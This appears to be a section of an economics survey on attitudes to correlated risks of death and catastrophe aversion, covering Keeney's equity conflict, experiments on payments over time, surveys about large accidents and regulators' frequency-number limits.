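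### Two leaders and a family of four

The US President and Vice President avoid flying together. Suppose every flight has an independent chance p of a crash that kills everyone on board. If the two leaders share an aircraft, both die with chance p. If they take separate aircraft, both die with chance p², and exactly one dies with chance 2p(1 − p). The expected number of leaders killed is 2p either way. With p = 1/1,000, separate flights cut the chance of losing both leaders from 1,000 to 1 in a million, but raise the chance of losing at least one from 1,000 to 1,999 in a million.

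Let L1 be the loss if one leader dies and L2 the loss if both do. The expected loss is pL2 with one aircraft and 2p(1 − p)L1 + p²L2 with two. The difference is p(1 − p)(L2 − 2L1), so separate flights are better exactly when losing both leaders is more than twice as bad as losing one. This condition is plausible because the Vice President is there to replace the President.

A family may prefer a risk of dying together to the same expected deaths spread out. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a 1/4 chance of dying whichever aircraft they board.

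| How the family travels | Deaths | Expected deaths | Expected number of bereaved survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on one aircraft | Four with chance 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Two on each of two aircraft | Two with chance 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| One on each aircraft | One for certain | 1 | 3 |

Schelling thought families should fly together and that society should encourage them to. ABC7 Chicago's *Mom, son die in crash; dad, daughter on other flight* (2009) quotes a mother of three who survived a crash and insists that her family fly together: "I wouldn't want to live without them." Rheinberger and Treich think it reasonable for the President to share an aircraft with his family but not with the Vice President.

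So correlation between deaths can be bad or good, but neither example is evidence against additive utility. Bereavement makes a survivor's life go worse, and losing both leaders might harm millions of citizens. If the coordinates describe how well people's lives go, not just whether they survive, correlation changes the marginal distributions in both examples, as it did for the two towns with boats.

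### Catastrophe aversion

Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion using mean-preserving spreads, which make the number of deaths more dispersed without changing the expected number. For example, a spread might replace 200 certain deaths with an equal chance of 0 or 400. One distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than another with the same mean if no planner with a concave utility function f(d) over the number of deaths d prefers the first. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers the less catastrophic distribution, so f must be concave, which means each further death adds a larger loss than the one before.

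With f(d) = −d², the expected utilities of the three arrangements for 100 people are −1 for the random victim, −1.99 for independent risks and −100 for the common risk. A concave f also makes the planner correlation-averse, as in Keeney's fish example. But catastrophe aversion also applies to comparisons in which individual chances of death differ, because f depends only on how many people die.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, is more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. This may be true even if utility is additive over people,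 since a loss on that scale would also ruin the lives of many survivors.

Giving extra weight to the worse off does not by itself make a planner catastrophe-averse, since a sum of the square roots of people's utilities is still additive. Applying a nonlinear function to the sum can favour either common or opposite fates. Suppose being alive has utility 1 and being dead has utility 0. Under a common fate, a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die. Under opposite fates, it decides which one of them dies. Marc Fleurbaey proposes valuing each outcome at the utility level that would be equally good if everyone had it. With square roots, the planner averages the two roots and squares the result. The common fate then has an expected value of 0.5 and opposite fates have 0.25, because this planner dislikes the inequality between a survivor and a victim. Bommier and Zuber instead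 use multiplicative utility, which favours opposite fates when its parameter is positive.

Rheinberger and Treich also ask how catastrophe aversion affects spending on safety. In their model, everyone pays equally for protection that reduces the damage to each victim. A utilitarian's best level of spending depends only on the expected number of victims. A catastrophe-averse planner spends more than a utilitarian, because protection does the most good when there are many victims, and the planner gives those cases the most weight. But this planner doesn't necessarily spend more when the risk is more catastrophic, since the effect depends on finer features of the utility function.

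### Keeney's conflict with equal risks

Many people also want risk to be distributed fairly. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) proved that a preference for equal risks conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Suppose two people face independent risks of death of 0.2 and 0, and a policy would change these to 0.1 each. The policy equalizes the risks and leaves expected deaths at 0.2, but it raises the chance that both people die from 0 to 0.01.

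| | Risks of 0.2 and 0 | Risks of 0.1 and 0.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deaths | 0.80 | 0.81 | +0.01 |
| One death | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Two deaths | 0 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

The policy is a mean-preserving spread. It changes expected utility by

0.01[f(0) + f(2) − 2f(1)].

If a planner favors the policy, the bracketed expression must therefore be positive. The same planner would prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death, which is risk-seeking.

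The result holds for any transfer of risk that narrows the gap between two people without reversing it. If their risks are p1 and p2, with p1 larger, moving an amount δ from the first person to the second raises the chance that both die by δ(p1 − p2 − δ), which is positive when δ is at most half the gap. If others are independently at risk, the transfer changes expected utility by this increase times the average of f(k) + f(k + 2) − 2f(k + 1) over the possible numbers k of other deaths. When exactly k others are certain to die, only the term for that k remains. So a planner who prefers more equal risks in every such case must be risk-seeking at every number of deaths.

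The converse is false, because the number of deaths can be more spread out without the risks being more equal. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three people with independent risks of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 to three with risks of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The number of deaths is more spread out in the second case, but the highest risk is also higher, so the risks aren't more equal in Keeney's sense.

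John Broome objected in 1982 that Keeney's approach leaves out an important kind of fairness. If utility depends only on the number of deaths, the planner must be indifferent between the certain death of a named person and a coin toss to decide which of two people dies, though most people would find the toss fairer.

The objection also applies to the example with 100 people. Everyone has the same 1% risk under all three arrangements, so their chances are already equal. Yet *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton et al., 1982), which reports a survey on this choice, notes that Keeney's equity condition implies a preference for independent risks over one random victim. Because the planner can't distinguish a random victim from a named one, the planner treats the random draw as if it placed the whole risk on one person.

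### Two people with dependent risks

Keeney's conflict also depends on the risks staying independent. In the example with risks of 0.2 and 0, the planner could toss a coin to decide who bears the risk of 0.2. Each person would then have a risk of 0.1, but they would never both die, and the distribution of deaths would not change.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend the analysis to dependent risks. For two people with a fixed number of expected deaths, the chance that both die determines the whole distribution of deaths. The distribution becomes more catastrophic exactly when this chance rises. In their main example, the risks start at 1/2 and 1/4 and are independent. A transfer of 1/8 makes both risks 3/8, but the result depends on how the new risks are related:

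| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the transfer | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After, never die together | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| After, correlation coefficient of −0.067 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After, independent | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| After, always die together | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

The coefficient of −0.067 is the critical value. To find it in general, write s1 for √(p1(1 − p1)), s2 for √(p2(1 − p2)) and ρ for the correlation coefficient. The chance that both people die is p1p2 + ρs1s2. Using a prime for values after the transfer, this chance rises exactly when

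ρ′ > [ρs1s2 − δ(p1 − p2 − δ)]/(s1′s2′).

Bernard and colleagues show that any transfer that leaves the correlation coefficient unchanged, or raises it, makes the distribution more catastrophic. Keeney's conflict therefore doesn't require independence, and a planner can avoid it only if the correlation falls far enough. This is impossible if one person was completely safe before the transfer, because the chance of two deaths was already zero and the distribution can't become less catastrophic.

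In the example, the risks that never coincide are both more equal and less catastrophic than the original ones. But the planner could get the same distribution of deaths without any transfer by keeping the risks at 1/2 and 1/4 and making sure they never coincide, so the reduction in catastrophe risk comes entirely from the lower correlation.

The transfer does change the worst case. With risks of 1/2 and 1/4, the chance that both people die can be anything from 0 to 1/4, depending on how the risks are related. With two risks of 3/8, it can be anything from 0 to 3/8. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for any number of people, one set of risks is at least as equal as another exactly when it allows every distribution of the number of deaths that the other allows. This is because a planner can make risks more equal by randomly reassigning people to the original risks, which doesn't affect how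 many die.

Catastrophe aversion matters when the planner doesn't know how the risks are related. Blanchet and colleagues consider protecting three buildings from an earthquake. If the planner fully protects two and leaves the third unprotected, exactly one collapses. If the planner shares the protection equally, each building has a 1/3 chance of collapse. Depending on how the risks are related, the outcome could then range from exactly one collapse for certain to a 1/3 chance of losing all three. A catastrophe-averse planner who focuses on the worst possibility would choose the unequal protection.

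Policies can also change correlation as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues suggest that better navigation systems in cars could make drivers' accident risks more equal by compensating for differences in skill, but a software bug could then cause many crashes on the same day.

### More than two people

With three people, the chance that everyone dies no longer settles which distribution is more catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues compare these two, which both have 1.8 expected deaths:

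| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Three deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution A | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Distribution B | 20% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

A planner who minds only deaths beyond the second prefers B, where the expected number of such deaths is 0.2 instead of 0.4. A planner who minds every death beyond the first prefers A, where the expected number is 0.8 instead of 1. Both planners have concave utility functions but they rank A and B differently, so neither distribution is more catastrophic than the other.

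For given individual risks, the most catastrophic arrangement makes deaths coincide as much as possible. In the least catastrophic, the number of deaths is always one of the two whole numbers on either side of the expected number. If three people face risks of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, expected deaths are 1.25. The most catastrophic arrangement then has a 50% chance of no deaths, a 25% chance of two and a 25% chance of three. The least catastrophic has a 75% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two.

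Bernard and colleagues show that the critical correlation for two people still applies in a larger group if, apart from the chance that nobody dies, the transfer changes only the chances that the first person alone dies, that the second alone dies, and that only these two die. This condition generally fails even when everyone's risk is independent, because a transfer between two people then also changes the chance that both die along with a third. Keeney's result for independent risks therefore needs its own proof.

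Zero correlation between every pair of outcomes isn't enough to guarantee Keeney's conflict. In one counterexample, three people have risks of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and a transfer makes all three risks 1/2. Every pair has a correlation coefficient of zero before and after the transfer.

| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Three deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the transfer | 6.25% | 50% | 31.25% | 12.5% |
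| After the transfer | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

The variance of the number of deaths rises from 0.625 to 0.75, as it always does when a transfer keeps every pair uncorrelated. But the chance that all three people die falls to zero, so some catastrophe-averse planners prefer the new distribution of risk. If a transfer can also change how the other people's risks are related, even the variance can rise or fall in a large enough group.

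### Which demands of fairness are compatible?

Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, listed six possible equity axioms for two people. They concern how a given number of expected deaths should be distributed over four outcomes: both die, neither dies, only the first dies, or only the second dies. Fishburn identified the largest sets of these axioms that a planner can accept together, first for a utility function that only has to rank the options and then for a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, which is more restrictive.

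*Measuring Equity in Public Risk* uses four gambles from Sarin (1983), each with one expected death, to show why expected utility is restrictive here. Three are the coin arrangements applied to deaths: common fate (both people die or neither does), opposite fates (exactly one dies) and independent risks. In the fourth, a named victim dies for certain.

A planner might think that it makes no difference which of the two people dies, but still prefer tossing a coin to choosing the victim in advance, because the toss gives both people a chance. The planner can consistently hold both views when only ranking the gambles, but not under expected utility, because a coin toss between two equally good outcomes has the same expected utility as either outcome.

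If the planner maximizes expected utility and treats the two people alike, the sign of f(0) + f(2) − 2f(1) determines the planner's preferences about both correlation and equality of risk. If it is positive, the planner prefers common fate to opposite fates, and prefers more equal risks when the risks are independent. If it is negative, the planner is catastrophe-averse and prefers opposite fates and less equal independent risks. So such a planner cannot both prefer more equal independent risks and be catastrophe-averse.

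Sarin's solution scores the number of deaths, the equality of the outcomes and the equality of people's chances separately, then weighs the scores against each other. In one version, the score for d deaths is −(d/2)², and an outcome gets a bonus if both people live or both die. Common fate beats opposite fates if the weight on the bonus is more than a quarter of the weight on deaths. Opposite fates always beat the named victim, which gets a penalty for unequal chances. Since this penalty depends on the probabilities and not on who dies, the total score isn't an expected utility over the four outcomes.

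Keeney and Winkler's 1985 paper *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* instead includes both kinds of equity in a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, part of which depends on each person's chance of dying. This makes the chances people faced part of the outcome, so dying after a fair coin toss is different from dying as the named victim. Like the extra coordinate for "everyone died", it makes the planner's preferences fit the theory by changing how outcomes are described.

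## Do people dislike correlated outcomes in experiments and surveys?

On average, people dislike positive correlation between payments to themselves at two dates, but the effect is often small, and about a third of subjects in one experiment seemed indifferent. In surveys about accidents and epidemics, most respondents accept or even prefer the option in which many people may die together. Few of those surveys clearly keep each person's risk the same across the options, so many answers may reflect views about fairness as well as correlation.

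### Payments to oneself at two dates

Part of this research began as a dispute over a 2012 experiment by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, in which subjects divided a budget between an earlier and a later payment. If each payment has only a 50% chance of arriving, discounted expected utility halves the value of both, so it predicts the same division as when both are certain. The subjects instead spread their money across the two dates more when the payments were risky.

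Spreading money across two payments makes a subject less likely to end up with nothing if separate draws settle the payments, but not if one draw settles both. In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Cheung (2015) compared these two procedures, which additive utility treats as equivalent, and found that using a single draw cut the effect in half, so the other half must have some other source. The whole effect disappeared when subjects chose from a list of fixed options instead of dividing a budget.

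In another comment, Miao and Zhong (2015) gave subjects similar decisions under a wider range of risks. They concluded that people's attitudes to risk and to shifting consumption over time are separate, and that a special preference for certainty doesn't explain the choices. Stanca counts their results as evidence that people hedge across dates. Separate attitudes alone wouldn't establish this, since people with the preferences Selden and Stux describe also have separate attitudes but are neutral to correlation.

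Andersen and colleagues studied correlation more directly with 413 Danes, a representative sample of adults, in autumn 2009. Subjects chose between two options that each paid out at two dates, from two weeks to a year apart. In one version the payments, in kroner, were:

| | With probability p | With probability 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 3,850 first, 100 later | 100 first, 3,850 later |
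| Option B | 3,850 at both dates | 100 at both dates |

The probability p rose from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. The options have the same marginal distributions only when p is 50%, where each date has an even chance of the large payment. When p is 20%, Option B gives a 20% chance of the large payment at each date, while Option A gives 20% at the first date and 80% at the second. Someone may therefore pick A just because it pays more on average.

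Andersen and colleagues used a model to interpret the other nine choices. The model curves the discounted sum of utilities by raising it to the power 1 − η, so η = 0 corresponds to additive utility. They used separate tasks to measure subjects' discount rates and attitudes to risk in a single payment, then estimated η to be 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.40.

Ignoring discounting, these estimates imply that at p = 50% the average Dane would value Option A as highly as a guaranteed 3,040 kroner split equally between the dates, and Option B as highly as a guaranteed 2,430 kroner split the same way. Correlation therefore lowers the value by about 610 kroner, out of an expected total of 3,950. The size of this gap depends on the form of the model, though allowing subjects to distort probabilities raised the estimate of η to 0.47.

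Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, did not assume a utility function. They offered 256 students in Rotterdam €5 or €10, with equal probability, at each of two dates. The two amounts were either always the same, always different or independent. For each arrangement, the students chose between it and sure amounts from €1 to €20 today, and Rohde and Yu inferred the arrangement's value from where they switched. They paid each student an average of €18.80, based on one randomly selected decision.

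All three arrangements have the same marginals. The table gives the average differences in value, as a percentage of the value of independent payments.

| Payment dates | Independent over same | Opposite over independent | Opposite over same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today and in 4 weeks | −0.7% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| In 1 week and in 5 weeks | −2.1% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| In 1 week and in 24 weeks | 0.8% | 7.1% | 8.0% |

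The differences in the last column are roughly €1, or one step on the list. They come almost entirely from a preference for opposite payments. The average student was nearly indifferent between independent and identical payments, although rank-based statistical tests did find a dislike of identical payments for two of the three pairs of dates.

A second lottery, with a 25% chance of €30 at each date, is less useful for measuring how much people like opposite payments. If the later payment is the opposite of the earlier one, the later payment's chance of being €30 rises to 75%, so the marginal probabilities change.

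Attitudes varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Rohde and Yu classified students by the attitude they showed in at least two of the three pairs of dates. Between 34% and 38% were neutral to correlation, depending on the comparison, and 12% to 17% liked it. Some of the neutral students may have had preferences too weak for steps of €1 to detect.

In an earlier experiment, Ebert and van de Kuilen (2019) asked subjects to choose directly between positively and negatively correlated payments. Subjects chose negative correlation 1.92 times out of three on average, compared with 1.5 expected from random choice. They could not express indifference, and the direct comparison may also have drawn their attention to the correlation.

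### Is a curved utility function the explanation?

Rohde and Yu's results are a problem for expected utility in general. Independent payments are an equal mixture of identical and opposite payments, because the second payment is as likely to match the first as to differ from it. Their expected utility must therefore lie halfway between those of the other two, whatever the utility function. So an expected-utility maximizer who prefers independent payments to identical ones must also prefer opposite payments to independent ones.

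Only 32% to 42% of the students had the same attitude in both comparisons. In the classification across dates, 12 of 251 were averse to correlation in both, while 48 were averse to it in one and sought it in the other. Rohde and Yu conclude that most of the students violated expected utility. Some of the inconsistency could be noise, since a careless answer about independent payments raises one measure of correlation aversion and lowers the other.

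Another explanation is that people may distort probabilities. Suppose someone adds up the two payments but gives the better half of the possible totals a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Identical payments total €20 or €10, which this person values at 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = €14. Opposite payments always total €15, so the person prefers them. Their utility function is a sum, but they don't maximise its expected value. In a third comment on Andreoni and Sprenger, Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) show that such weighting can explain why subjects spread risky payments over time.

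These experiments therefore give better evidence against the expected value of a sum than for any particular curved function. The experimenters fixed the distribution of payments at each date, but subjects may save or borrow, and then the total matters. Andersen and colleagues assume that subjects can't do this freely. Even if they can, it probably explains little when payments are €5 or €10, because someone who spread the money over months of ordinary spending would be almost neutral to risk in the total.

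People have also shown correlation aversion in choices that don't involve time. Andersen and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Detlof von Winterfeldt with gambles over petrol and minced beef. In a typical choice, one gamble gave an even chance of both goods or neither, and the other gave an even chance of the beef alone or the petrol alone. Sixteen of the 18 subjects clearly showed correlation aversion. Andersen and colleagues also cite a study in which people donating to uncertain aid projects were averse to correlation between improvements in water supply and in sanitation.

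### Not noticing correlation, and not knowing it

A person who seems neutral to correlation may not have noticed it. Economists call this correlation neglect. For example, someone may read the same forecast in three newspapers and treat it as three independent opinions. *Correlation Concern* (Ellis, 2021) cites several experiments in which people misperceived correlation, including work by Enke and Zimmermann and by Eyster and Weizsäcker.

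Suppose a regulator ignores the fact that two banks hold the same assets. The regulator may be neutral to correlation, or may dislike joint failures but not have noticed the overlap. Learning about the overlap would change which situation the regulator prefers only in the second case.

Rohde and Yu varied how easy the correlation was to see. Half the students read the chances at each date separately, followed by a sentence about how the payments were related. The other half read a list of the possible pairs of payments. Measured correlation aversion didn't differ between the groups, which suggests that failing to notice the correlation doesn't explain most of the neutrality. However, for identical and opposite payments, both groups also saw the same diagram of the possible pairs, which weakens the test.

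They also checked whether a desire for early information was hiding a dislike of correlation. With identical or opposite payments, the first payment reveals the second. Half the students therefore learned all the results at the end of the session, while the rest learned them as the payments arrived. The timing made no difference to correlation aversion either.

People may also notice that correlation matters but not know what the correlation is. In Ellis's example, one bet pays $100 if tomorrow's highest temperature is below 30°C, and another pays $100 if it is at least 86°F. These temperatures are the same, so the two bets together always pay $100. Someone who can't convert between the scales may still prefer a sure $100, fearing that both bets could lose.

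Now let the person choose between

- a single bet that wins $100 below 30°C and loses $100 otherwise, and
- a pair of bets, one that wins $100 below 30°C and one that loses $100 at 86°F or above.

These are also identical. But a risk-averse person who thought the original bets tended to win or lose together should choose the new pair over the single bet, because it looks safer: a win on one part would tend to offset a loss on the other. No single belief about the correlation can explain preferring the simpler option in both cases. That preference shows a dislike of not knowing the correlation. In Ellis's model, such a person judges each option by the correlation that would be worst for it.

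Larry Epstein and Yoram Halevy ran a 2018 experiment, summarised by Ellis, in which subjects bet on pairs of events without knowing how the events were related. Most subjects made choices that didn't fit any probabilistic belief about the correlation, and most of those subjects liked bets that didn't depend on the correlation at least as much as bets that did.

This kind of unease can't explain the results on payments over time, because the experimenters told subjects how the payments were related. It may affect decisions outside the laboratory, though. A regulator, for example, rarely knows the chance that two banks will fail together.

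### Deaths that come together

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys in which people chose between policies that put others' lives at risk. Thirteen indicate that people accept catastrophes, three indicate catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. But catastrophe aversion concerns only the number of deaths. To isolate attitudes to correlation, a survey must also keep each person's chance of dying the same.

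In their technical note *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues asked subjects to choose between two of the arrangements compared in the previous section. Either one person out of 100, not yet identified, dies for certain, or all 100 face independent 1 in 100 risks of death. Of 118 subjects, 100 chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the study, 42 of their 53 subjects chose the independent risks.

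A distinction in Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, may help explain why answers to this question are so unstable. People may dislike large numbers of deaths, or they may dislike having a single draw decide the fate of a whole group. Usually both concerns count against the same option. For example, if 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, a common disaster is worse than separate risks on both counts. In Hammerton's question the two concerns conflict. The certain death rules out multiple deaths, but the victim is picked by a single draw over the whole group, whereas with independent risks each person has their own draw. Small changes in wording might therefore change which concern matters more to respondents, though neither study tests this explanation.

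Keller and Sarin's best-known question doesn't keep individual risks equal. A disease threatens 100 islanders, and a health officer has 3,000 milligrams of serum.

| | Everyone gets 30 mg | Only the 50 northerners get serum, 60 mg each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk to each northerner | 10% | 5% |
| Risk to each southerner | 10% | 15% |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of deaths | 3.00 | 2.96 |

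All but one of the 53 subjects gave everyone the same dose. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting catastrophe, because equal doses increase the spread in the number of deaths. But the difference in spread is tiny, while unequal doses triple the southerners' risk relative to the northerners'. The risks are also independent under both policies, so the correlation doesn't change. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the choices almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that people want equal risks, but it shows almost nothing about how they feel about deaths occurring together.

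Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's "Asian disease" problem only partly isolates the effect of correlation. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves exactly 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. If the 200 survivors are chosen at random, everyone has a two-thirds risk of death under both programmes, and only the correlation between their deaths differs. But the problem doesn't specify how the survivors are chosen, so some readers may imagine that the first programme favours particular people.

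The answers depend heavily on the wording. James Druckman later repeated the problem and added a version that mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved.

| Wording | Tversky and Kahneman: chose the certain outcome | Druckman: chose the certain outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 68% |
| "400 people will die" | 22% | 23% |
| Both | not asked | 43% |

Since the consequences are the same in every row, these figures can't all reflect a fixed attitude to correlation. Olivola and Sagara changed people's answers by first showing them different patterns of death tolls from other events. Fischhoff described the outcomes in terms of deaths and varied the numbers, and at least 70% of subjects chose the gamble each time. Judging by Druckman's figures, a more balanced wording might have reduced that majority considerably.

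### One large accident or many small ones

Other surveys are about accidents instead of probabilities. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to reduce large accidents.

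The question is whether a death counts for more when it is part of a large accident. This differs from a gamble on the total number of deaths, because the total is the same in both cases. A planner who cares only about the total is therefore indifferent, however catastrophe-averse they are. Respondents may also have thought that a railway with 25 fatal accidents must have more serious problems than a railway with one. In Rheinberger's survey about road accidents, participants said that the planner should be accountable for repeated small accidents but attributed rare large ones to chance.

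Carlsson and colleagues asked similar questions about traffic safety in Sweden. Members of the public preferred preventing frequent accidents that each kill one person to preventing rare accidents that kill many. Among public administrators, about 40% wanted to prioritise large accidents, about 40% wanted to prioritise small ones, and the rest had no preference.

Some researchers have estimated how the perceived harm of an accident grows with the number of deaths. If d deaths cause harm d^γ, a value of γ above 1 means that harm grows more than proportionally. In Rheinberger's road survey, the estimate of γ was 0.84, so an accident that kills 100 people counts for about as much as 48 accidents that kill one person each. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues call this reduced sensitivity to large losses "psychophysical numbing".

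The evidence for catastrophe aversion includes two surveys. In one, 22 senior French administrators gave answers that implied strong aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about constraints that the question left out. In the other, Itaoka and colleagues asked about energy policy and found that people focused more on how many people a nuclear accident would kill than on its probability. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread nuclear accidents because they have little control over them, whereas road accidents are familiar. If these explanations are right, neither survey measures an attitude to correlation that would carry over to other hazards.

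### Sharing a loss with other people

The surveys about lives are all hypothetical, because researchers can't make anyone's death depend on a subject's answer, but experiments with money can have real consequences. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, gave participants in Rome €20 each, with a 5% chance of losing it. In one condition, each participant had a separate draw. In the other, a single draw decided whether everyone lost their money or everyone kept it.

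On average, participants said they would pay €2.21 to remove the risk with separate draws and €1.92 with the common draw. A participant's own expected loss was €1 in both cases, so someone who cared only about their own money would have offered the same amount in each. Manghi and Di Cagno call the difference the "shared burden effect", meaning that people see a risk as less severe when others bear it too.

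The effect is about 13%, from a single experiment with a final sample of 91. The reported statistical test has 99 degrees of freedom, but a paired comparison of 91 people would have 90. Free-riding might explain the effect. If participants thought anyone's payment would cancel the common draw for the whole group, they had a reason to offer less and hope someone else would pay.

Manghi and Di Cagno also asked people how much of an imaginary €100,000 they would give to eliminate the risk of a fatal illness or of nuclear war. The average answers were about €54,500 for the illness and €41,700 for nuclear war. This comparison is weak evidence about attitudes to correlation, since the two risks differ in probability and in many other ways.

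In an earlier experiment on losses that Rheinberger and Treich describe, Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that was independent of other people's losses than against one that others would suffer at the same time. This fits the main result. Rohde and Rohde found the opposite for gains, where people wanted their own risks to be independent of others'. Envy could explain the result for losses, since losing money feels worse when others keep theirs, but it doesn't obviously explain the result for gains. Experiments in which one person chooses risks for two people are inconclusive. López-Vargas found that subjects took substantially more risk when both people would get the same result, but two other studies didn't support this.

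### Regulators' limits on large accidents

Regulators of dangerous industries often cap both the risk to any individual, which restricts the marginal distributions, and the frequency of accidents of different sizes, which restricts the joint distribution.

The second limit is usually a frequency-number line. For each number of deaths d, the regulator sets a maximum for F(d), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least d people. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight, downward-sloping line. If the slope is 1, the maximum frequency falls by a factor of 10 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 10, and if the slope is 2, it falls by a factor of 100.

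Suppose 100 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident there. If every accident kills one person, there is a fatal accident once in 10,000 years on average. If one explosion would kill all 100, it happens once in a million years. To compare these arrangements with a line of slope γ, we multiply each frequency by d^γ:

| | 100 separate risks | One common risk |
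| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope 1 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Slope 2 | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |

With a slope of 1, both arrangements come equally close to the limit, but with a slope of 2, the common risk comes 100 times closer, even though each person's risk is the same. Rheinberger and Treich therefore interpret a slope above 1 as catastrophe aversion.

Britain and the Netherlands have used different criteria for accidents that kill many people. The British Health and Safety Executive's 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats accidents with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if they are more likely than once in 5,000 years. British analysts have usually drawn a line with a slope of 1 through this point. The Dutch guide value of the 1990s had a slope of 2. It allowed a hazardous plant to have an accident that killed 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, and one that killed 100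 or more once in 10 million years. Dutch authorities had to take this value into account but could depart from it. Either country may have changed its criteria since then.

A frequency-number line can give strange results whatever its slope. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed in 1997 that using one amounts to judging a plant only by the accident size at which it comes closest to the limit, or exceeds it most. Suppose accidents that kill d or more people may happen at most once in 100d years. A plant with an accident that kills exactly ten people once in 900 years fails, because the limit for ten or more deaths is once in 1,000 years. A second plant passes with accidents of every size from 1 to 100 deaths, each as frequent as the line allows, even though it has 0.052 expected deaths a year and the first has only 0.011. Anyone who thinks harm grows at least in proportion to deaths should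 prefer the first plant, which fails.

Regulators could avoid this by setting a limit on expected harm. They would choose a value of γ, multiply the frequency of each size of accident by d^γ, where d is the number of deaths, and add up the results. With γ = 2, the first plant scores 0.11 and the second 1.95, so the ranking is sensible. A value above 1 still penalises deaths that occur together, but the regulator counts accidents of every size instead of only the largest. Another proposal adds a multiple of the standard deviation of deaths to the expected number of deaths.

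In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that the public seemed more willing to accept many small accidents than rare severe ones, even when the small accidents did more harm in total. Most of the surveys Rheinberger and Treich review suggest the opposite. The survey answers depend too much on wording and context to justify a slope below 1, but they also give regulators little basis for using public opinion to defend a slope of 2.

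## How does the additive assumption change the value of preventing a collapse?

If civilisation collapses and never recovers, every later period is bad. A risk of such a collapse therefore makes the outcomes of different periods as strongly correlated as the probabilities for each period allow.

Suppose each of the next two centuries is either good or ruined, and there is a 10% chance of a permanent collapse at the start of each. The first century then has a 90% chance of being good, and the second has an 81% chance. The table compares this case with one where temporary disasters strike the two centuries independently, but each century has the same chance of being good as before.

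| | Permanent collapse | Independent temporary disasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both centuries good | 81% | 72.9% |
| Exactly one good | 9% | 25.2% |
| Both ruined | 10% | 1.9% |
| Expected number of good centuries | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Equally good sure number, multiplicative utility with a = 1 | 1.42 | 1.56 |

A planner with additive utility is indifferent between the two columns, with or without discounting. With many periods, the planner's discounted expected utility is

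∫ e^(−θt) s_t u(c_t) dt,

where s_t is the chance that civilisation survives to date t, c_t is consumption if it does, and θ is the rate of pure time preference, which gives later dates less weight just because they are later. We set the utility of life after a collapse to zero. The formula uses only the chance of survival to each date, which is that date's marginal distribution.

When the only risk is a permanent collapse, these survival chances also determine the joint distribution, including the correlation between periods, because a good period can never follow a ruined one. Preventing a collapse changes the marginals, so an additive planner also values it, and the additive assumption can only affect how much.

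### Two planners who agree until the risk depends on them

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, compare an additive and a multiplicative planner in a model of economic growth and climate change. Production emits greenhouse gases, and the stock of these gases raises the hazard rate μ, which is the yearly chance of collapse if none has happened yet. What people do before a collapse has no effect on welfare after it, so the planner can reduce the risk but can't prepare for life afterwards. If the collapse comes at date T, the two planners' utilities are:

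- Additive: ∫ e^(−θt) u(c_t) dt, from 0 to T.
- Multiplicative: [1 − exp(−a ∫ u(c_t) dt)]/a, with the integral again from 0 to T.

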